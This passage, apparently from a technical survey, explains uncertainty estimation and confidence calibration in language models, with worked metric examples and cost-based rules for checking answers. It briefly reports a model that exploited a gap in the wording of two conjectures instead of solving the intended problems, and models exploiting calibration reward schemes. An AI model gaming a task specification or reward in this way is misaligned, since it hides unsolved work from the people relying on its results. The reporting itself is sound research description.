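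Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, point out that the two opposed models have maximal epistemic uncertainty if it is defined as disagreement, and almost none if it is defined by how many models remain plausible. The dispute is over what the learner is supposed to know. Revealing which of the opposed models was right would make the answer certain, so learning the right model is worth 1 bit. Revealing the true probability to the ignorant learner would still leave, on average, 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the answer. Mutual information therefore correctly measures how much knowing the right model would help to predict this answer, but it is a poor measure of how much the learner has learned so far.

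The average entropy has a different problem, because it comes from the same imperfect models. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available data. The true ambiguity of the test images stayed the same, but in three of four cases the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty started high and fell as the training data grew. The estimate had therefore included some of the models' lack of knowledge.

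In practice, estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are often strongly correlated. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, an ICLR blog post by Kirchhof and colleagues, cites experiments by Mucsányi and others in which the rank correlation between the two was between 0.8 and 0.999 for all twelve methods tested. The aleatoric estimates were also about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting inputs unlike the training data, which epistemic estimates are supposed to detect.

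Models can also agree because they share a gap in their knowledge. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) gives an equation in which the models' average divergence from a reference distribution equals the mutual information plus a "systematic gap", the divergence of their averaged prediction from that reference. If two models both predict 50/50 when the true probabilities are 90/10, the mutual information is zero and the systematic gap is 0.74 bits. Comparing the models with each other would not reveal this gap. The problem may be worse in larger models. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes work by Fellaji and Pennerath in which estimated epistemic uncertainty shrank as models grew, even with little training data.

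Defenders of mutual information mostly argue that it is useful. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges its drawbacks but cites its success in detecting misclassified inputs and in active learning, where a system chooses which examples people should label next. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for its success in active learning. They treat mutual information as an estimate of how far a model's entropy would fall with unlimited new data, and show that this estimate can be far off. In their simple test cases, it was a better estimate of how much the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters, which matters more when choosing the next example. They also warn that uncertainty alone doesn't reliably indicate whether to trust a model, and that developers have to test its predictions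 against real outcomes.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) replaces entropy with variance. It measures the epistemic part by the variance of the models' probabilities for each answer, arguing that this avoids the violations Wimmer and colleagues found. Variance does fix one of them. If a learner considers every probability from 30% to 70% equally plausible, the mutual information is 0.039 bits. Moving the range to 45% to 85% raises this to 0.043, although its width is unchanged, while the variance stays the same. However, the variance is still higher for the two opposed, certain models (0.25) than for the learner that knows nothing (0.08), so anyone who objected to mutual information on that ground should object to variance too.

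The distinction also depends on whether a system can ask questions. A chatbot's uncertainty about the patient's age is irreducible if it has to answer the dose question immediately, but reducible if it can ask for the age first. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the two categories suit chatbots poorly, but they would keep the terms as rough labels if researchers define them and say what each estimate is for.

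### Tests on ambiguous questions

Most tests of uncertainty measures use questions with one right answer. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) explain why the measures do well on these questions. They define epistemic uncertainty as the divergence of the model's distribution over answers from the true distribution. When only one answer is right, this divergence is the negative base-2 log of the probability the model gives that answer. A model that splits its probability evenly between four answers gives the right one at most 25%, so its epistemic uncertainty is at least 2 bits. High entropy therefore guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. Low entropy usually means low epistemic uncertainty, as long as the model is rarely both confident and wrong.

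That guarantee does not hold when a question has several right answers. A 50/50 prediction has no epistemic uncertainty if the true distribution is also 50/50, but it has 1 bit if only one answer is right. Tomov and colleagues prove that no calculation on the model's distribution alone can distinguish the two cases.

To test this, the researchers needed the true distribution of answers to each question, which they estimated by counting how often English Wikipedia supports each answer. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", they counted 31 cases for heat (35%), 32 for fuel (36%) and 25 for oxygen (29%). They used 468 questions from MAQA, a dataset of questions with several right answers, and 2,553 from AmbigQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions. They tested six versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. For mutual information, they combined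 three different models.

The table gives the range of scores across models. The score is the chance that, of two questions, the measure assigns more uncertainty to the one where the model is further from the true distribution. As with AUROC, guessing would score 0.5.

| Measure | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Highest answer probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
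| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Mutual information | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Mutual information, which is supposed to isolate lack of knowledge, was the most consistent measure on TriviaQA but no better than chance on MAQA. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the measures were the opposite of what they should be, with higher uncertainty where the model was closer to the true distribution.

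These scores do not show how well the measures detect wrong answers. A model that always answers "fuel" to the fire triangle question is always right, but it is scored as far from the true distribution because it never mentions heat or oxygen. Wikipedia counts are also a doubtful standard for some questions, since how often Wikipedia mentions a diabetes drug is weak evidence of how often a doctor should prescribe it.

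*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tested how well semantic entropy predicts errors, counting an answer as right if it matched any accepted answer. On clear questions, errors became much more common as semantic entropy rose. On ambiguous questions, the error rate was similar whether semantic entropy was low or high.

They then trained a second model to estimate whether a question was ambiguous, and used its estimate to adjust the predicted chance of error. They scored each method by discarding the answers it rated most likely to be wrong. A score of 0 means the method did no better than discarding at random, and 1 means it discarded every wrong answer first. For Qwen3-14B, the adjustment raised the score of semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.508 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.761 on TriviaQA. About 16% of TriviaQA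 questions are ambiguous, although researchers usually treat them as having one answer.

One of their examples is "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" The accepted answers include 256 (the total) and 21 (the number before the difficulty stops rising). The error predictor gave the model's answer a 73.8% chance of being wrong using semantic entropy alone, and close to 0% with the adjustment. But the ambiguity estimates were weak. The second model gave the Pac-Man question a 53% chance of being ambiguous, and gave 44% to "How many lines are there in a sonnet?", which has one answer. Its AUROC for spotting ambiguous questions was 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA. For these two datasets, Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose their settings using the same questions they reported results on, so the gains may be somewhat optimistic.

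Questions with several right answers seem to cause more trouble for uncertainty measures than ambiguously worded questions do. *MAQA* (2024) found that the measures' AUROC fell much more from single-answer to multi-answer questions on the MAQA dataset than on AmbigQA. The suggested reason is that most ambiguous questions still call for a single answer, so a model may pick one reading and respond as if the question were clear.

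### Entropy and the amount of evidence

Entropy depends on the shape of a distribution, not on the amount of evidence behind it. Before checking any of a new system's answers, the pharmacist might put the chance of a right answer at 50%. After 28 checks, with 13 right answers and 15 wrong ones, the estimate is about 47%. The entropy of the next outcome is about 1 bit in both cases, although the pharmacist knows much more about the system after the checks.

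In *An Unforeseen Equivalence between Uncertainty and Entropy*, Muller looked for an entropy-based measure that does reflect evidence in Beta trust models, which use an agent's record to estimate the probability that it will behave well. These models start by treating every probability as equally plausible. After s good and f bad outcomes, they represent the belief about the agent as a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1, which generally narrows as the record grows. They define uncertainty as r/(n + r), where n = s + f is the number of observations and r is a constant that the designer chooses.

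Muller's measure is an expected divergence. Draw two probabilities, x and y, at random from the current belief. Compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between an outcome that is good with probability x and one that is good with probability y, then average over all such draws. In nats, the result is

E[D(x‖y)] = (f + 1)/(n + 2)² + (s + 1)/(n + 2)² = 1/(n + 2)

With r = 2, the Beta model's uncertainty is 2/(n + 2), twice this divergence, so the two rank beliefs in the same order. The table compares this measure with the parts of the entropy decomposition.

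| Record | Total entropy (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Muller's divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No observations | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 2 good, 1 bad | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 13 good, 15 bad | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Average entropy rises here as evidence accumulates, because the pharmacist becomes more certain that the system is right only about half the time. Mutual information falls, as a measure of ignorance should, but it depends on both the number of outcomes and how they divide between good and bad, while Muller's divergence depends only on the number.

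Muller calls the equivalence surprising and says the proof doesn't explain why it holds. The equivalence is exact only for Beta distributions, and a language model has no count of observations for each question. For groups of models, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes a similar measure, the expected pairwise Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the models' predictions in pairs. It becomes infinite if two models are certain of different answers, but a related version based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays between 0 and 1 bit.

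### Checks a user can make

A user with a single chatbot can still look for the source of its uncertainty by changing the question and checking whether the entropy falls. Without an entropy score, the pharmacist can ask the question several times in fresh conversations and check whether the answers agree.

Hou and colleagues' method generates several clarifications of a question, gets the model's answers to each version and applies the entropy decomposition with clarifications in place of models. Suppose the replies to the dose question split evenly between dose A and dose B. If the model always gives A for an adult and B for a child, the mutual information between answer and clarification is 1 bit, and the uncertainty came from the question. If the replies still split evenly for each patient, the mutual information is zero, and the clarification has not reduced the uncertainty. High mutual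 information across clarifications therefore points to an ambiguous question, whereas across models it points to lack of knowledge.

Users may have to add the missing detail to ambiguous questions themselves. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, identified ambiguous questions with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. People rated only 53% of its follow-up questions as helpful.

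If making a question more specific lowers the entropy, the original was probably ambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite work by Huang and others in which rewriting underspecified questions improved the accuracy of the answers. Rewording a question without changing its meaning can reveal uncertainty that the entropy for a single wording misses. For example, if one wording always produces dose A and another always produces dose B, each has zero entropy even though the answer depends on the wording.

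If entropy stays high once the question is clear, the pharmacist can paste in the relevant page of a drug reference. A large fall in entropy, like the one Kossen and colleagues saw when they gave Llama-2-7B the relevant passages, suggests that the model lacked the information. However, the source has to be right. *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2025) found that correct context improved both accuracy and confidence, but that uncertainty measures did not reliably expose misleading context. If the page is outdated, a fall in entropy could just mean that the model is repeating it.

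If none of these changes lowers the entropy, the question may have several good answers, or the model may be unable to use the source. The pharmacist can ask the model to list the options and explain how to choose between them, then check each option against a reference.

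## Checking whether the measure predicts errors

The pharmacist can't tell from an entropy value how likely an answer is to be wrong. A developer first has to compare the system's scores with answers that people or programs have marked right or wrong. This comparison can test calibration, which is whether answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It can also test ranking ability, which is whether wrong answers get higher uncertainty scores than right ones. A measure can do well on one test and fail the other.

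### Entropy is not a probability of error

Questions with higher entropy can have a lower error rate, even if the model is perfectly calibrated and always gives its most likely answer. On questions with two possible answers and probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), the entropy is 1 bit and such a model is wrong 50% of the time. On questions with five possible answers and probabilities of (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the entropy is about 1.77 bits, but the model is wrong only 40% of the time.

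This happens because the error rate depends only on the probability of the answer the model gives, while entropy also depends on how the rest of the probability is divided. If the other 40% all went to one rival answer, the entropy would fall to 0.97 bits and the error rate would still be 40%. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, call the probability that a specific answer is right "confidence" and the spread over all possible answers "uncertainty". They associate confidence with accepting and ranking answers, and uncertainty with deciding whether to abstain or use a tool. In their terms, a pharmacist deciding whether to accept or check a single answer needs to know the model's confidence in that answer.

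With only two possible answers, entropy determines the probability of the more likely one. An entropy of 0.47 bits always means a 90/10 split, so a calibrated model with that entropy is wrong 10% of the time. But real models are often badly calibrated, and then even the probability of the chosen answer is a poor guide to the error rate.

### Turning a score into an error probability

With enough labelled cases, a developer can convert any score into an error probability. The simplest method, histogram binning, is to group answers with similar scores and count the errors in each group. Suppose the pharmacy system answers 1,000 questions with known answers, and 200 of its replies have a semantic entropy between 0.5 and 1 bit. If 30 of those 200 are wrong, the developer assigns an error probability of 15% to any new reply in that range.

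Platt scaling fits a smooth curve instead:

p(error) = 1/(1 + e^−(As + B))

Here s is the score, and A and B are constants. As *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) explains, the developer chooses the constants that make the observed right and wrong labels most probable, using cases held back from the model's training. If the fit gave A = 2 and B = −3 for entropy in bits, an entropy of 0 would mean a 5% chance of error, 1 bit 27%, and 2 bits 73%.

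Two other common methods are isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases, and temperature scaling, which divides the model's logits by a single constant. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) applies both methods and Platt scaling to stated confidence. Temperature scaling has no counterpart to the constant B, so it leaves a stated confidence of 50% at 50%, even if those answers are right only 30% of the time.

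In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), Platt scaling did best overall across token probability, semantic uncertainty and confidence expressed in words. Temperature scaling did worst. Isotonic regression was unstable with few labelled cases, which matters to a pharmacy with only a few hundred marked answers.

If a developer applies any of these methods to entropy alone, the curve rises with entropy, so it would still give the five-answer question a higher chance of error than the 50/50 question. The developer could avoid this problem by scaling the probability of the chosen answer instead.

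### Measuring calibration and ranking

Suppose a system gives 100 answers. It states 90% confidence in 50 of them, and 35 of those are right. It states 60% confidence in the other 50, and 25 of those are right.

A reliability diagram plots the observed accuracy of each group against its stated confidence. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. Here the system was 70% accurate when it stated 90% confidence, and 50% accurate when it stated 60%. Both points fall below the diagonal, so the system is overconfident.

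Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

In the example, ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15. ECE does not show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident, and its value depends on how the researcher groups the answers. A useless score can also get a good ECE. A system that stated 60% for every answer would have an ECE of zero here, because 60 of the 100 answers are right, but its scores would not help the pharmacist decide which answers to check.

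The Brier score avoids the grouping problem by comparing each stated probability p with its outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A system gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The system in the example scores 0.255, which is worse than the 0.240 it would get by stating 60% every time.

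A formula known as Murphy's decomposition explains the difference:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the calibration error calculated with squared gaps, and comes to 0.025. Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy differs from the overall accuracy, and comes to 0.010. The last term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240. It depends only on the overall accuracy, so it is a property of the set of answers, not an uncertainty measure. The system does separate better answers from worse ones, but its overconfidence raises the score by more than this separation lowers it.

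AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The 60 right and 40 wrong answers make 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 875 pairs the right answer has the higher confidence, and in 1,150 the two are tied. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (875 + 575)/2,400, or 0.60.

If the developer relabels 90% as 70% and 60% as 50%, the ECE falls to zero and the Brier score falls to 0.230. The AUROC stays at 0.60 because the order of the answers has not changed. A developer with labelled cases can therefore correct poor calibration fairly easily, but correcting poor ranking requires a better uncertainty score.

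### Good ranking with poor calibration

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found this pattern in 10,705 answers from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model that was right about 81% of the time. They trained a correctness probe on about 75,000 marked answers and compared it with several signals that needed no such training, none of which was entropy. Laya, in the table, is a separate small model that outputs a probability without writing any text.

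| Signal | AUROC | ECE | Brier | Brier after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness probe | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Mean log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Laya's judgement of the answer | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Gemma's judgement, in a second request | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
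| Always stating the overall accuracy | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Gemma's stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe, but it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It took only eight different values, mostly near the overall accuracy. The probe ranked answers far better but was underconfident, partly because Alves and Vermeersch gave right answers less weight in its training. Platt scaling then cut the probe's ECE from 0.22 to 0.006. It barely improved the Brier score of stated confidence, because stated confidence ranked answers so poorly.

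The AUROC for token log-probability depended on which tokens were averaged. It was 0.80 when the average covered only the answer, and 0.64 when it covered everything the model wrote, including formatting and a longer explanation.

These results come from one small model, and 98.5% of the answers are to questions from SQuAD, which come with a passage containing the answer. On 164 questions about common misconceptions, the probe's AUROC was only 0.62, against 0.66 for Gemma's own judgement, and there were too few questions to tell which was better.

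Sometimes a score is still not worth using after recalibration. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1 made 554 placement decisions with an average token-based confidence of 97%, but only 53% were right. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.442 to 0.157 and the Brier score from 0.439 to 0.271, but stating 53% every time would have given a lower (better) Brier score of 0.249. The AUROC was about 0.63 before and after scaling.

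The size of the correction needed can also differ between groups of users. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested two models, Qwen and Jais, on medical questions. Their token probabilities were overconfident in both languages, and a single temperature removed most of the calibration error. But both models needed a higher temperature for Arabic than for English, so a correction fitted on English questions would probably leave the Arabic answers overconfident. Rescaling confidence also doesn't make answers more accurate, and Jais was only about seven percentage points better than guessing in Arabic.

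### One hundred conjectures

Researchers can use the same metrics to judge a model's forecasts of its own success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study shapes. The model could include only conjectures it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. It stated its probability of solving each one on August 12, 2026, and worked on them until September 1, using web search, computation and parallel copies that checked one another's work. The solutions it found are formalized in the proof checker Lean.

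Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 problems from the main analysis. Eight already had solutions before the model gave its forecasts, and three turned out not to be clear true-or-false questions. In the other two, the model exploited a gap in the wording instead of solving the problem the original mathematicians intended. That left 87 problems, of which the model solved nine.

| Stated probability | Problems | Mean forecast | Solved | Share solved |
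|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

The mean forecast was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but the actual success rate was 0.103. The forecasts were too high in every band, so the ECE of 0.513 is the gap between these two averages. The Brier score was 0.351. Forecasting 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25, and always forecasting the actual success rate would have scored about 0.093, although nobody knew that rate in advance.

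The ranking was much better, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or above (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician with limited time would have done well to start with the problems the model rated highest and ignore the probabilities themselves.

Even so, the ranking only slightly improves the forecast for any one problem. Replacing each forecast with the success rate of its band gives a Brier score of about 0.083, compared with 0.093 for a constant forecast. This gain is an optimistic estimate, because the success rates come from the same problems being scored.

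The AUROC is also very uncertain because only nine problems were solved, and several of those are closely related. Three concern one family of equations, and a single argument solved two others. When Khaitan and colleagues accounted for such links in a slightly larger set of 92 problems, the 95% interval ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes the chance value of 0.5. They also do not show that the model spent equal effort on each problem. If it spent more effort on the problems it rated highly, the forecasts would look more informative than they were.

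The selection rule probably made the overconfidence worse. If a model's estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, keeping only those above 50% favors the ones that are too high. The study cannot show how accurate the model's forecasts are for problems it considers itself unlikely to solve. The study also tested forecasts of solving a problem, not entropies of answers, and a model that forecasts badly might still be good at spotting errors in a finished proof.

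Khaitan and colleagues trace many of the failures to cases where the model treated a plausible first step as most of a proof. For example, it estimated a 90% chance of solving one problem, but reduced the problem to inequalities that it could not prove.

### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested stated confidence in answers rather than forecasts. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, 50 of each of four types: spatial reasoning, precise calculation, recalling a specific word from a well-known book, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Fifteen models answered every question three times, giving a probability from 0 to 100 with each answer. One human volunteer also answered them, with internet access and one minute per question.

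Each question had four options, so someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the models did worse. This comparison is a little unfair because the appropriate baseline depends on how many questions a model answers correctly, so the table also gives the score each participant would have had by always stating its own overall accuracy.

| Participant | Accuracy | Brier | Brier for stating own accuracy | ECE |
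|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the same Brier score to three decimal places and a lower ECE. Claude matched Gemini's Brier score with fewer right answers because its probabilities were more informative. By the same comparison, the volunteer's confidence was the most informative of all, although one person's result is weak evidence about people in general. Claude Opus 4.1 did slightly worse than the random-guessing baseline, but its confidence was still somewhat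 informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was no better than a constant, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's was much worse.

Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation. More reasoning improved GPT-5's Brier score from 0.141 at the low setting to 0.117 at standard, but the high setting was slightly worse, at 0.121. Newer models were not always better, since Flash-Lite was one of Google's most recent and did worse than some older models.

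On the unknowable questions, the best models were underconfident. They tended to give their confidence as 25%, as if guessing at random, but were right more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues consider this the safer error. It would mean some unnecessary checks for the pharmacist.

### Harder questions and newer models

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that calibration depends heavily on how difficult the questions are. In a preregistered study of 11 models, including GPT-o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on hard question sets, such as law-school logic problems, and mostly underconfident on easy ones.

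To vary the difficulty while keeping the task the same, they had the models guess how long a person of a given age and sex would live, and state the probability that the guess was within a given margin. US life tables gave the true probability. The models' stated probability rose as the margin widened, but by less than the true probability did. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2% on average and the true figure was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the true figure was 92.0%.

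This "hard-easy effect", which psychologists have long observed in people, complicates recalibration. If a developer lowers all of a model's confidence scores by its average overconfidence, the scores will still be too high on hard questions and will fall even further below the true accuracy on easy ones. Reasoning models were much better calibrated on the life-expectancy task, with an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for models that answer without reasoning at length first.

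In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested more recent models on 41 questions about financial documents, asking each question three times. When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers, with an average of 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence in most answers, with an average of 94.5%, and 94.8% of those answers were right. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, Claude's accuracy in that range fell to 88.9%, but its average confidence was still 93.5%.

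The automatic marking made the models look more overconfident than they were. A later audit found that the marking sometimes rejected right answers in an unexpected format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". When irrelevant documents were present, the models had stated at least 80% confidence in 72% of the answers originally marked wrong. A provisional correction lowered that share to about 50%.

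GPT-6 models were still overconfident. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested gpt-6-luna and gpt-6-sol on judging whether texts contained hallucinations. Their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 18 and 16 percentage points, respectively, and their expected calibration errors were 0.187 and 0.157. On one kind of hallucination, gpt-6-luna was right less than half the time at every confidence level from 55% to 95%.

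The same study included several models built to make decisions rather than write text. Differences between datasets accounted for 58% of the variation in their overconfidence, and differences between models for only 15%. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's published calibration figure, and needs labelled cases from the intended task. How well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones can vary just as much. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), confidence was unrelated or negatively related to accuracy in five of six models.

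### How post-training affects calibration

Overconfidence in neural networks was known before chatbots. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) showed that the networks of the time were often overconfident, and made temperature scaling a standard remedy.

Language models at first looked more promising. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that they found P(True) fairly well calibrated for large models on many single questions. But OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 then showed that the model was well calibrated after its initial training on text and became less so after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant through example conversations and human ratings.

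*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the calibration of six open models before and after post-training, using the token probabilities of the four options in MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but also raised ECE by 0.131. Putting the questions in the chat format that assistants normally use added another 0.027 to ECE. The increase in ECE varied widely between models. In chat format, it rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B.

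For most models, P(True) and stated confidence, which both involve asking the model for its confidence, were also worse calibrated after post-training.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then showed each model a possible answer either as its own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The models' confidence in the same answer averaged 16 to 27 percentage points higher when it was presented as their own, depending on how the researchers asked for it. GPT-5.2 had a similar bias of 8 to 22 points. The models' ratings were also inconsistent, because when they rated all four options one at a time, each presented as their own answer, the ratings added up to between 198% and 315% instead of 100%.

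A developer can use this finding without retraining the model, by copying its answer into a new user message before asking for a confidence score. This lowered average ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on MMLU. But it may not help much with ranking answers by how likely they are to be right. Confidence did not clearly separate right answers from wrong ones in either arrangement, so much of the gain may come from lower scores for right and wrong answers alike.

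### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Part of the problem is that many developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *SanSi* (2026) explains that when such a model chooses between options, its expected reward is the probability it places on the right one. It maximises this by putting all its probability on its best guess, even if it is only 60% sure of that guess.

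Damani and colleagues (2025) proposed a reward that also depends on stated confidence, a method called RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the reward as

R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score for that answer. Suppose the answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 100%, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. If it states 60%, the expected reward is 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, the highest possible. In general, the best expected reward for an answer with probability a of being right is a², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that Damani and colleagues proved both properties for a class of scoring rules.

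A logarithmic penalty would also reward accurate probabilities, but it has no upper limit. Suppose the model's best answer to a hard question has a 20% chance of being right. Under a logarithmic penalty, giving that answer with exactly 20% confidence has an expected reward of about −0.30, while the model could get 0 by stating 0% confidence in an answer that is certain to be wrong. Under the Brier penalty, the best answer has an expected reward of 0.04, so it is still the better choice. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found models exploiting some reward schemes of this general kind on practical datasets.

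Training with calibration rewards has produced moderate improvements. *SanSi* compared it with ordinary supervised training on a decision-making model. On tasks similar to those in training, ECE was 0.129 with the calibration reward and 0.149 without it. In three repeated runs, ECE fell from 0.099 to 0.093, from 0.100 to 0.071 and from 0.079 to 0.064, while accuracy stayed at about 72%. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that lowered Brier scores on mathematics and factual questions and made the answers more accurate. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the Brier reward by also using the confidence that a model states during its reasoning.

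A model trained with a good incentive may still be miscalibrated in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) lists limited training data, imperfect optimisation and changes in the kinds of question people ask among the reasons. It advises developers to check calibration separately on held-out cases. For the pharmacy, these would be marked questions about drug doses and interactions that were not used to train the model or fit its confidence scores.

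## Setting a threshold for accepting or checking an answer

The error probability at which the pharmacist checks an answer should depend on how much harm an error would do and how much work a check takes. A 5% chance of error might be acceptable for a question about storing tablets but not for one about a child's dose.

### The cost rule

Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs L, and that checking an answer costs c and always reveals an error. If an answer has a probability p of being wrong, accepting it has an expected cost of p × L, while checking it costs c whether it is right or wrong. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

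p × L < c, which means p < c/L

If an error is 20 times as bad as a check, the pharmacist should accept answers with an error probability below 5% and check the others. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces rules of this kind to Chow, who in 1970 worked out how to weigh errors against rejected cases.

In an example with invented numbers, a pharmacy system gives 1,000 answers, with L = 20 and c = 1. Of these, 600 have a 2% error rate, 250 have 8% and 150 have 40%, which makes 12 + 20 + 60 = 92 errors.

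| Policy | Cost of checks | Cost of accepted errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all 1,000 | 0 | 92 × 20 = 1,840 | 1,840 |
| Check all 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Check the 400 with an 8% or 40% error rate | 400 | 12 × 20 = 240 | 640 |
| Check only the 150 with a 40% error rate | 150 | 32 × 20 = 640 | 790 |

The rule gives the cheapest policy, which is to check the 400 answers above the 5% threshold. If an error cost only 5, the threshold would rise to 20% and the pharmacist should check only the 150 riskiest answers. If an error cost 200, the threshold would fall to 0.5% and every answer would need a check.

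If the pharmacy has staff time for only 150 checks, it should check the 150 riskiest answers, which contain 60 of the 92 errors. For this, the system only has to rank the answers well by risk, whereas the c/L rule also requires calibrated error probabilities.

Real checks miss some errors. If a check finds a share d of the errors, the threshold becomes c/(d × L). In the example, a check that finds only half the errors raises the threshold from 5% to 10%, so the 250 answers with an 8% error rate are no longer worth checking.

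### Coverage and selective risk

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold, and otherwise abstains or passes the case on. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

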